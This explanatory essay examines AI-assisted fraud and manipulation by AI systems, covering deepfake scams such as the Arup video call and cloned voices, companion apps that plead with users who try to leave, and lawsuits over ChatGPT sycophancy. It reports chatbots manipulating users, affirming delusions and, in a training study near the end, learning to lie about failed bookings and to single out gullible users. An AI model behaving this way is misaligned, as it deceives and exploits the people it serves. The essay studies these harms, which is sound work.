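# Fraud and manipulation as neglected harms of generative AI

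## What fraud and manipulation mean here

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video. Fraudsters use them to cheat people, for example by copying a daughter's voice and phoning her mother to ask for money. Conversational AI can also manipulate its own users, for instance by exploiting a lonely person's feelings to keep a chat going. Both harms depend on how people respond to what a system produces, and Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found that developers and researchers give them less attention than their share of recorded incidents would suggest. Judging that claim requires definitions, because "fraud" and "mani­pulation" cover different things in different documents.

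### Fraud and its neighbours

Fraud is deception for gain, usually of money, at the victim's expense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds broad agreement that the core of deception is intending someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This does not require a lie. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a flight can talk about real, recent plane crashes and let the friend draw the wrong conclusion.

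Persuasion is more open, since the person being persuaded generally knows that someone is trying to change their mind. Coercion is open too, but it works by removing every acceptable option except one, so that even a victim with sound judgement does what the coercer wants. Philosophers have often described manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor simply rational persuasion. That category is large and has blurry edges. For example, most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, yet it is not obvious that the pictures manipulate anyone.

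### Four criteria for manipulation

Carroll and colleagues consider only systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it. They describe four elements that a definition might include (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each, but do not offer a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* for some behaviour if, roughly, the behaviour earns it more reward during training. A more exact definition uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the system's decisions, through the states of the world they affect, to the quantity the system is trained to maximise. If a path from decision to reward passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. A video recommender rewarded for watch time over many weeks has such an incentive, since changing the viewer's habits can increase watch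 time. But an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn the behaviour during training. It is not strictly necessary either, because a system could behave manipulatively by chance.

The *intent* criterion is meant to separate patterns of behaviour from chance, and it assumes nothing about machine minds. A system intends a behaviour if observers can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. One proposal counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and none of them was better according to its own world model and goals. This test is hard to apply to language models because researchers have no agreed way to identify a world model in their internal workings. Without the intent criterion, however, the definition would include a system that took a harmful action once by chance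 while exploring its options.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, since people cannot consent to influence they do not notice and may fail to resist it. It is less clear what the person must be unaware of. A user might not know that an AI is operating at all, how its makers trained it, or how it arrives at its outputs, which hardly anyone knows about any system.

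One test for the remaining term, *harm*, is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, had the system not acted. Applying it requires estimating how the person would have changed anyway and deciding which changes are bad. Making organ donation the default on a form exploits people's inertia and greatly increases registrations. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing a person's deliberation is itself a harm. But a definition that leaves out harm could oddly include a program that puts maths exercises in a helpful order, because such a program also sets out to change what students believe.

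### A chatbot that pleads

The criteria are harder to apply to a real case, though each looks reasonable on its own. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) covers companion apps, which companies market as friends, partners or emotional support. The researchers had a language model write the user's side of short chats on six popular apps, sent a goodbye after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used what they class as emotional manipulation. In a later experiment, they used this wording from the audit: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

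The companies behind the five apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they have a financial incentive to prolong sessions. But the criterion concerns what training rewarded, which an outside audit cannot reveal. The plea could come from training on engagement, from the description of a character, or from imitation of the many novels in which somebody begs somebody to stay. The differences between apps only partly support a financial explanation. The sixth app, Flourish, sold no premium extras and produced no such replies, but among the three apps that carried advertising, the shares of such replies varied widely, at 59%, 57% and 13.5%.

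The audit provides only partial evidence of intent. The pleas recur too often to be accidents and appear after very little interaction, so they look like default behaviour. But the replies don't show whether anything that could be called planning lies behind them.

The plea is hard to call covert, because it is in plain view. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that a person is aware of as persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it, and as coercion if they do not. In the later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues coded 250 chats in which participants wrote back after a manipulative farewell, and in 75.4% of the coded cases the participant said again that they were leaving. That is hardly assent, but it does not look like coercion either, since a prominent button for ending the conversation was on the screen.

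One solution is to ask whether the *objective* is hidden, whatever the message looks like. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from the user. The companion's neediness is visible, but the commercial value of a longer session is not. The definition can therefore cover the companion, but the same sentence then manipulates a user who takes it at face value and not one who recognises a sales technique. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define these terms, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases. The pleading companion seems to be one of those cases.

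Participants who received the plea quoted above stayed about 26 seconds longer on average than those who received a neutral goodbye, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The extra time is a trivial harm for most of them, but it might not be for someone who already depends on the app. Anyone who considers overriding a stated wish to leave a harm in itself will see harm here regardless of how long people stayed.

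A definition that required all four criteria would probably not count the plea as manipulation. A looser one is more useful for sorting evidence. *Manipulation by the system* happens when an AI system influences its own user by covert or exploitative means, whether or not anyone intended it. The plea openly plays on guilt and good manners, so it qualifies as exploitative rather than covert. Deciding what is exploitative takes judgement, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

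### Two routes to harm

Manipulation by the system harms the user. *AI-assisted fraud*, in which a person uses generative AI to deceive someone else for gain, usually harms someone who did not use the system, a *third-party victim*. The user is the fraudster, and the system does what the fraudster wants. A mother who gets a call in her daughter's cloned voice, for example, did not choose the voice-cloning tool, agree to its terms of use or see the warnings it showed the fraudster.

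*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a large database of risks, also known as the MIT AI Risk Repository. One of the database's two sorting schemes helps to keep these routes apart. It classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them and whether the outcome was intentional. AI-assisted fraud is classed as human and intentional, while the pleading companion is classed under AI, with intent left open. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies, since many risks arise from interactions between people and AI systems.

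Some cases are mixed. A criminal may set up a chatbot that courts victims for weeks, or may exploit the trust users already place in an assistant to extract information from them. Both are fraud because a person directs the deception and collects the proceeds, even though the victim is talking to an AI system.

### Three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes three layers at which researchers can assess a system for such harms, each adding context to the one before. It illustrates the layers with misinformation, but the cloned voice works equally well as an example.

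At the *capability layer*, researchers examine the system and its outputs. They test whether it can convincingly copy a particular person's voice, and whether its filters block attempts to do so without that person's permission. The answers matter, even though no one has lost money at this stage.

The *human interaction layer* covers what happens when people use the system or encounter its output. In this case, that includes whether the mother believes the call, whether she pays, what might have made her hang up, and how much trouble the fraudster has getting a usable recording. Weidinger and colleagues include effects on people who are merely exposed to AI output, so the layer can include third-party victims.

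The *systemic layer* concerns effects on society, the economy or the natural environment. If such calls become common, people may stop trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and banks may have to stop identifying customers by voice, neither of which would be visible in a single call.

The boundaries between the layers are gradual, and the layers are not ranked or sequential. An expert who attacks a system to see what it will produce is testing its capabilities, but the effort the attack takes is also evidence of how easily a criminal could do the same. Weidinger and colleagues mainly argue that context determines whether a capability leads to harm, so tests of the first layer, where most existing evaluations fall, cannot establish whether a system is safe.

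### Risks, harms and incidents

Rao and colleagues take their definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A *risk* is the possibility that harm will occur, and it becomes a *harm* once the damage is done. A *risk assessment*, broadly defined, is any document or test that identifies what harm a system might do. It can range from a company's safety framework to a line in a *model card*, the document a developer publishes alongside a model, often with a section on its risks and limitations.

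The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported cases of harm or near harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an *incident* as an alleged harm or near-harm event, to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. As a practical test, a system is not implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Malicious use qualifies, and one example of near harm is a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee steps in when the victim is about to transfer money. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the database records public allegations and does not rule on whether each one is true.

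The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a separate term, *hazard*, for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The transfer that the bank employee stopped seems to be a hazard under that definition but an incident in the other collection.

### Where the categories put them

A *risk taxonomy* sorts possible harms into named categories, and no two of the main ones treat fraud and manipulation alike. Weidinger and colleagues put fraud under "Malicious Use", together with cheating, forgery and impersonation scams. They put "Persuasion and manipulation" under "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms", next to overreliance. This entry covers exploiting users' trust and nudging or coercing them into acting against their will. Covertness is not part of it, so the pleading companion fits without the difficulty described above. The cloned voice is harder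 to place, because it is a tool of fraud but using a person's likeness without consent has its own entry among the integrity harms.

Slattery and colleagues, who collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, group fraud and manipulation in sub-domain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which belongs to the domain of malicious actors and misuse. The sub-domain covers people using AI to gain a personal advantage over others, so manipulation here means something people do with AI. Examples include students handing in generated essays, fake websites, invented faces on social media profiles, impersonation of relatives, blackmail, and humiliating or sexual imagery of real people.

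What AI systems do to their own users mostly belongs elsewhere in the Repository. In domain 5, on human-computer interaction, sub-domain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers users who trust a system too much, treat it as human or come to depend on it emotionally, and 5.2 covers the loss of human agency when people hand over their decisions. The companion's plea is probably closest to 5.1. But manipulation also appears in domain 7, both as a means by which a system might pursue goals of its own and as a dangerous capability. Fraud also appears outside its own category. The detailed notes on sub-domain 4.1, which is about large-scale disinformation and surveillance, discuss phishing messages that use the cloned voice of a loved one. Slattery and colleagues say that their domains overlap.

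A third approach classifies incidents by the damage they cause, whatever the method. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine types, such as financial, psychological and reputational, and one incident can involve several. Fraud and manipulation are not among the nine types. The call to the mother would count as a financial harm and perhaps a psychological one.

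Any count of "fraud and manipulation" therefore depends on the classification scheme used. Sub-domain 4.3 includes plagiarised essays and sexual deepfakes but leaves out most of what a companion app might do to its user. Adding domain 5 would cover the companion app, but it would also include people who trusted a tool too much without anyone manipulating them. Rao and colleagues base their main comparison on the Repository's scheme, so the neglect they report mainly concerns what people do to each other with AI.

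## How cases of fraud and manipulation unfold

In most reported cases of AI-assisted fraud and of manipulation by AI systems, the AI output is one step in a longer sequence of otherwise ordinary messages, conversations and payments. The fraud cases are generally better established because police investigated them and there is money to trace. Most public evidence about chatbots manipulating their users comes from lawsuits, where one side's lawyers choose what to quote.

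### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported, but he then joined a video conference and saw what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

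The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police's reconstruction of the video meeting. (A deepfake is an image, recording or video in which AI imitates a real person.) The police believed that the fraudsters had made the meeting in advance from public video clips and voice recordings of the finance chief, so nobody on the call was responding to the employee. The fraudsters then ended the meeting on some pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. This fits the employee's recollection, in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, that the "CFO" mostly gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry.

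The deepfake therefore had the fairly narrow purpose of overcoming the doubts that a typed message had raised. After that, typed messages were enough again.

Arup has confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters used fake voices and images. The account of how they made the video is less certain, because it is based on what investigators believed. The case was still open in June 2024, and the government's reply did not identify the culprits or their software.

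The employee trusted faces and voices he knew, and he deferred to a senior executive who wanted secrecy. Nobody had broken into Arup's computers. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025). Social engineering means tricking people instead of breaking into computers.

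Checking the video for harmful content would probably have found nothing, since finance chiefs discuss transfers all the time. The tool that made it might have blocked copying a real executive's face without permission, and a detector for synthetic video might have helped if someone had been running one during the meeting. Hong Kong police recommend checks that need no software, which are to ask the person on the screen to turn their head or to test them through conversation. A recording would have failed both tests, but the employee would have had to be willing to question his boss in the middle of a confidential deal. These checks may also stop working in time. Greig later used open-source software to make a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes, though it wasn't particularly convincing.

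The loss also depends on what happens after the deception succeeds. In March 2025 a scammer contacted the finance director of a multinational company over WhatsApp and used what police called digital manipulation to impersonate someone. The director sent the money. Four days after the first contact, police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and withheld more than US$499,000 of it, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

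### A daughter's voice on the phone

Sharon Brightwell, a retired woman in Dover, Florida, lost $15,000 in 2025 to callers who may have cloned her daughter's voice. The fullest account is *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of a report by the local television station WFLA.

Brightwell answered a call and heard a young woman sobbing. The woman said she had been texting while driving, had hit a pregnant woman, and no longer had her phone because the police had taken it. A man then took over, introduced himself as her lawyer, and asked for $15,000 in cash as bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying this could affect her daughter's credit. Brightwell withdrew the money and put it in a box, and a driver came to the house to collect it.

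The callers then tried again, saying that the unborn child had died and that the family, who were "Christian people", would agree not to sue in return for another $30,000. This time Brightwell's grandson stepped in. He was on the phone with a family friend, who called Brightwell with her real daughter, still at work, on the line.

It is uncertain how much of this involved AI. Brightwell is sure the voice was her daughter's ("I know my daughter's cry"), and her family suspects that the callers took samples of it from videos on social media. But detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI, according to FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. Neither station mentions a recording of the call, and without one it would be hard to tell a cloned voice from a sobbing stranger. The stations also differ on the phone number, which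 affects how convincing the call was. WFLA reported that it looked like her daughter's, while FOX 13 reported that the caller explained why she was calling from a different number.

Fear for a child and a demand for immediate payment left Brightwell little time to think, and the warning about the bank discouraged her from talking to the one outsider she was about to meet. A check of the audio would have revealed almost none of this, because the lawyer, the excuse for secrecy and the courier were not part of the cloned speech. A clip of a woman crying about a car accident could come from a radio drama. The most useful thing a voice-cloning service could have done was probably to ask for proof that the daughter agreed to the copying. Brightwell's family now recommends agreeing on a code word for emergencies, so that relatives can check who is calling.

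### Famous faces and false romances

In Hong Kong, fraudsters have also used deepfakes of celebrities and government officials to promote dubious investments. They hope viewers will trust the investment because they trust the person who appears to recommend it. Police learned of 21 such clips between November 2023 and May 2024, 19 of them from public reports. The platforms removed all 21 when police asked.

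The government's reply adds that police had received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result of these clips. Some people may still have lost money, since victims may not report a loss or may not mention the video that led them to a fake investment site. But the clips are documented only as attempts at fraud, and a list of incidents can easily hide that no losses were confirmed.

Checking the output would be more likely to work here than in the Arup case. A well-known official promising returns on an investment is suspicious in itself, and the clip was public, so strangers could report it. A moderator would still need to know whether the official had made the recommendation.

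Romance scams have produced larger known losses. In 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a scam in which, The Record reported, the fraudsters used deepfake software to replace their faces on camera. The fraudsters courted people online and drew them into cryptocurrency schemes. According to crypto.news, they had operated since October 2023 and had taken about HK$360 million (roughly US$46 million), and some members earned more than HK$100,000 a month. These were arrests, not convictions. The total covers the whole operation, so it does not show how much money depended on the face-swapping. Messages and photographs alone might have persuaded some victims to pay.

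The scheme exploited loneliness and affection. A video call is the obvious way to check whether an online partner is real, but face-swapping lets a scammer pass that check and reassure the victim. Someone inspecting the output would see only an attractive person chatting on camera. The face need not belong to anyone famous, so a filter that protects celebrities would not help. Some suppliers, however, apparently know that they are selling to criminals. The Record cites a United Nations report that found more than ten deepfake software providers selling on the messaging app Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia.

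Some deepfake frauds don't depend on manipulating anyone's feelings. In the first case that Hong Kong police detected, a syndicate was suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The case involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people. The fraud targeted finance companies and relied on their accepting a face on a screen as proof of identity. A reliable detector for synthetic faces might have been enough to stop it, because the deception consisted almost entirely of the image.

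### A chatbot that agrees

An AI system can manipulate a user without any criminal being involved, and the user often starts the conversation for ordinary reasons. According to the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a court filing published by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project, ChatGPT running on GPT-4o confirmed to Michael Lines that he was Jesus Christ and told him that doubt was "part of the journey". When he called it his "bestie" and said it felt like a sister, it replied, "I'm here with you—forever and always." On 28 March 2025 he wrote that he needed help. His lawyers allege that the chatbot, by then in the role of God, answered that it was not going anywhere and did not direct him to a crisis line.

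The lawyers say that the product isolated Lines from his friends and family. In an amended complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), lawyers for Allan Brooks, another user, say that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness, and that the crisis damaged his finances, reputation and emotional health.

Chat logs make part of these accounts unusually easy to check, since both the user and the company can retrieve what the chatbot wrote. But lawyers pick the worst passages from what may be very long conversations. The logs also cannot prove the claim that OpenAI "deliberately designed" GPT-4o to create emotional dependence, because that would take evidence of decisions inside the company. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* notes that OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in past lawsuits. But in April 2025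 the company acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, as PPC Land discusses in its coverage of a lawsuit by Florida. Lines's conversation in March came before that update, so the admission only suggests what could have gone wrong in his case.

If the allegations are right, the harm depended on a wish for company and the common tendency to treat agreement as confirmation. Lines seems to have sought reassurance from the same source that fed his belief. This would count as manipulation by exploitative means even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

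A check of the chatbot's individual replies would have caught part of this. A reviewer who saw it confirm that a user was Jesus Christ should have noticed a problem. The remark about doubt is harder to judge, because a counsellor or a priest could say the same thing to someone else and do some good. "Forever and always" would be unremarkable in a love story. Whether these sentences are dangerous depends on what the user believes and what came before, so checking single replies would miss much that a reader of the whole conversation would see.

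### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, explained that filing separately lets each state use its own laws, including those on consumer fraud (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Texas reportedly followed later in October (Newsroom America, *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation*, 2026).

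Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* and found that they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims to customers, especially parents. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and assistance with violence and suicide. The complaints also cover more than manipulation. The states object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about tests of autonomous agents.

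The states suing OpenAI present ChatGPT's sycophancy, its habit of telling users what they want to hear, and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. Arizona alleges more specifically that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to the Associated Press report *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

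The states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers that it had introduced in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". According to company figures reported by Levy, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity,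 and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it.

These figures are evidence against the suggestion that typical teenage use is unhealthy, but we can learn little from them about the people in the complaints. The average can be under 15 minutes even if a few teenagers talk to the chatbot for hours, and teenagers who use it for homework may also confide in it.

The eight complaints are also not fully independent evidence. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. Iowa's petition cites earlier private lawsuits, including one by parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide and another by parents whose teenage son died after ChatGPT allegedly told him a mixture of drugs was safe. Adding the state suits to the private ones may therefore count some events twice.

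The human responses at issue are trust in a listener who seems sympathetic and, for teenagers, the temptation to confide in someone other than a parent. Output checks should catch some of what the states describe, such as advice to take a lethal combination of drugs or a message telling a child to keep secrets from their parents, because the text itself is dangerous. Dependence is harder to detect this way because it could develop through hundreds of replies that are each merely pleasant.

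### Mechanism, frequency and the missing comparison

Case reports are good evidence of how a harm can happen. One employee paid US$25.6 million after watching a fake finance chief on video, which shows that such a video can be convincing enough to enable fraud. A second case with the same steps strengthens this explanation. In May 2024, another impostor, also posing as the chief financial officer of a British head office, contacted a worker at a multinational trading company in Hong Kong on WhatsApp. They met by video for almost 30 minutes, during which police believe the impostor played altered footage, and the worker received instructions to transfer nearly HK$4 million.

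It is unclear how often such frauds happen. The legislator who questioned the Hong Kong government cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there in the first quarter of 2024, compared with a year earlier. The government replied with a list of three police cases since 2023, not counting the fake celebrity clips. Both figures could be correct if the study counted attempts that nobody reported to the police, but neither can be worked out from the Arup case. Large losses and new methods attract reporters, and Brightwell's case is public partly because she wanted to warn others. Greig says his understanding is that such frauds happen more often than many people realise. He may well be right, but he gives no count.

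It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. The closest comparison to Brightwell's case is a fraud led by Stefano Zanetti that reached victims in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and February 2022. His associates phoned elderly people, said that a relative (usually a grandchild) was in custody and needed bail, and sent a courier to collect cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced to More Than 15-and-a-Half Years in Prison* (2026) reports that he accepted responsibility for losses of between $1.5 million and $3.5 million, and does not mention AI.

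So the story about bail can work without a cloned voice, or at least prosecutors can explain its success without one. But the comparison is uncertain, because the AI Incident Database lists what appears to be a related Canadian ring under *Scammers accused of preying upon worried grandparents. What happened?* (2025) and describes its use of voice cloning as alleged. If the allegation is correct, some of the supposedly ordinary calls may have involved AI; otherwise, the database has included an ordinary fraud among its AI incidents. The database's own test is whether the harm would have happened anyway, and applying it to an unrecorded phone call involves a good deal of guesswork.

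A cloned voice might help scammers even when the scam could work without it. It could persuade people who would otherwise hang up, get victims to pay more, or let a small group make more calls. A victim's account can't show which of these effects occurred, because the victim never heard the same call without the cloned voice.

The chatbot cases also leave the cause uncertain. Brooks's lawyers stress that he had no earlier mental illness, which makes it more plausible that ChatGPT contributed to his crisis. But people sometimes develop delusions for the first time without a chatbot, and someone who is already becoming unwell may start using one more. The order of events in the logs could help distinguish these explanations, especially if a belief first appears in a chatbot's reply rather than in the user's messages. Even then, the logs would not show whether Brooks would have become ill without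 ChatGPT.

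## Why testing a model alone misses these harms

In several of these cases, checking only the AI output would have missed most of the harm. Some researchers argue that the same is true of fraud and manipulation in general. Their argument has five premises: the same output can be harmless or fraudulent depending on who sends it to whom; harm can build up over a conversation; the victim is often absent from the test; training a system on its users' approval can teach it to manipulate them; and developers bear little of the harm to outsiders. The evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

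### The same email from someone else

Phishing messages defraud people, usually by getting them to open a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that the message itself is usually ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attached file. The malicious part is in the file, which the model writing the email never receives. Making a model refuse all phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse all emails, including legitimate marketing.

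This is a problem for testers too. Suppose a tester asks a model to write a stern note from a manager telling an employee to approve a payment today. Whether the model should write it depends on who is asking and why.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. By similar reasoning, a voice-cloning service could refuse to copy any voice until the speaker has recorded their agreement, so the premise is stronger for text than for voices.

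In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that the claim is too sweeping. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes judgement. This seems right, and the two sides are not far apart, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless.

Developers can also obtain some of the missing context. Hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than any single request, and investigators may have the finished attack as evidence of what the user intended. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users, for example through their employer or identity checks like those at banks, because context inferred from a request is easy to fake. Anyone can type that they work in marketing. Both approaches could reduce fraud, but they use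 information that a test of the model's answers would not include.

The premise also depends on how much of the fraud a single system carries out. A chatbot that writes one email has very little evidence that the email is part of a fraud. An AI agent that also builds the fake login page and sends the link handles the malicious part too, so it has better grounds for refusing. A careful fraudster could still divide the work among several systems.

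### Harm that builds up over a conversation

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static tests, which examine isolated inputs and outputs, from interactive ones, which follow a conversation as it develops or measure its effects on the user. The paper describes two ways static tests can miss harm.

Harm is *compositional* when each reply looks harmless but the repetition does damage. A companion app may seem friendly if it tells a user once that it missed them, but if it says so every time the user mentions seeing friends, the user may start to feel guilty about going out. Harm is *emergent* when it appears only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' expressions of emotion, selfhood and relationship appeared disproportionately later in conversations, where a test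 of the opening reply would miss them.

Critics say these tests assume a "universal" user. Models adapt to what people reveal about themselves, including their emotional state, so the replies a calm researcher gets may be a poor guide to those a desperate person would get. A reviewer can also label a reply manipulative, but someone has to study people to find out whether it changed anyone's decision.

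Better tests of models might answer these objections. A language model can play the user for many turns and react to what the chatbot writes, and the audit of companion apps described earlier used a short version of this method. Ibrahim and colleagues accept much of this. They count such simulations as interactive tests, and they say that once experiments on people have linked a pattern of model behaviour to an effect, a cheap static test for the pattern can stand in for the experiment. But simulated users tend to flatten differences between people and misrepresent marginalised groups, and the users most at risk may also be the hardest to imitate.

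### Victims who never appear in the test

Ibrahim and colleagues separate harm to the user from harm to "external subjects", a group that includes victims of deliberate misuse. A tester can play the fraudster and check whether a system will write the message, but the loss depends on the person who receives it. Sharon Brightwell avoided making a second payment because her grandson happened to be on the phone with a family friend, which no one could have predicted by examining the caller's audio.

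Customer feedback misses these harms too. A fraudster has good reason to give a convincing email a thumbs up, and the person who receives it has no way to rate it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's safety tests that could block a launch in early 2025 were mostly about direct harm by a malicious user. Such tests include the attacker but not the victim. They are even less suited to manipulation by the system, where the user is the victim and there may be no attacker.

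A developer can recognise some frauds without a victim. For example, a request to write a text message that poses as a bank and asks for passwords is already suspicious. Researchers can also send test messages to volunteers and count how many respond. But a trial that compares one message with another does not measure how many messages a fraudster can afford to send.

### What each contact costs

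Some invented figures illustrate why volume matters. A scam pays when

response rate × average loss > cost per contact.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people contacted responds and loses $2,000. Each contact then brings in $0.20 on average. The table compares a fraudster who spends $1 on each contact with one who spends $0.05.

| Cost per contact | Average takings per contact | Result for a million contacts | Response rate needed to break even |
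|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.20 | $800,000 loss | 1 in 2,000 |
| $0.05 | $0.20 | $150,000 profit | 1 in 40,000 |

The message is equally persuasive in both rows, so a test of persuasiveness would find no difference between them. But a fraudster who understood the arithmetic would not run the expensive version, while the cheap version takes $200,000 from about a hundred people.

The example assumes that AI lowers the total cost of a contact, which is uncertain. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that writing scam messages was already cheap without AI. In disinformation campaigns, they expect distribution, such as maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators, to cost more than writing. If the same is true of the scam above, and 90 cents of each dollar goes on reaching people, the cost would fall only to $0.90 even if AI made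 the writing free, and the scam would still lose money. AI would make more difference where labour is the main expense, as in a romance scam that takes weeks of conversation.

Spam filters lower the response rate, and banks and police sometimes recover the stolen money, so the fraudster doesn't always keep everything the victim loses. If they recovered half of it in this example, each contact would bring in $0.10, still enough to pay for the cheap version.

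### Training on approval

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from examples of good answers, and in *preference training*, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. Paid annotators have usually supplied those judgements, but ratings from users are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of what might happen if a developer trained on user ratings.

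The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. A second model wrote thousands of opening situations. The chatbot replied, and another model played the user and rated the reply, in place of a real thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot. They never instructed it to manipulate anyone.

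Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four of their settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
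- In advice chats, users were undecided about trying something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave better ratings later in the chat.
- In political chats, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the groups differently earned the most approval, so training favoured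 the use of any cue that told them apart. The effect did not require a description that called the user gullible.

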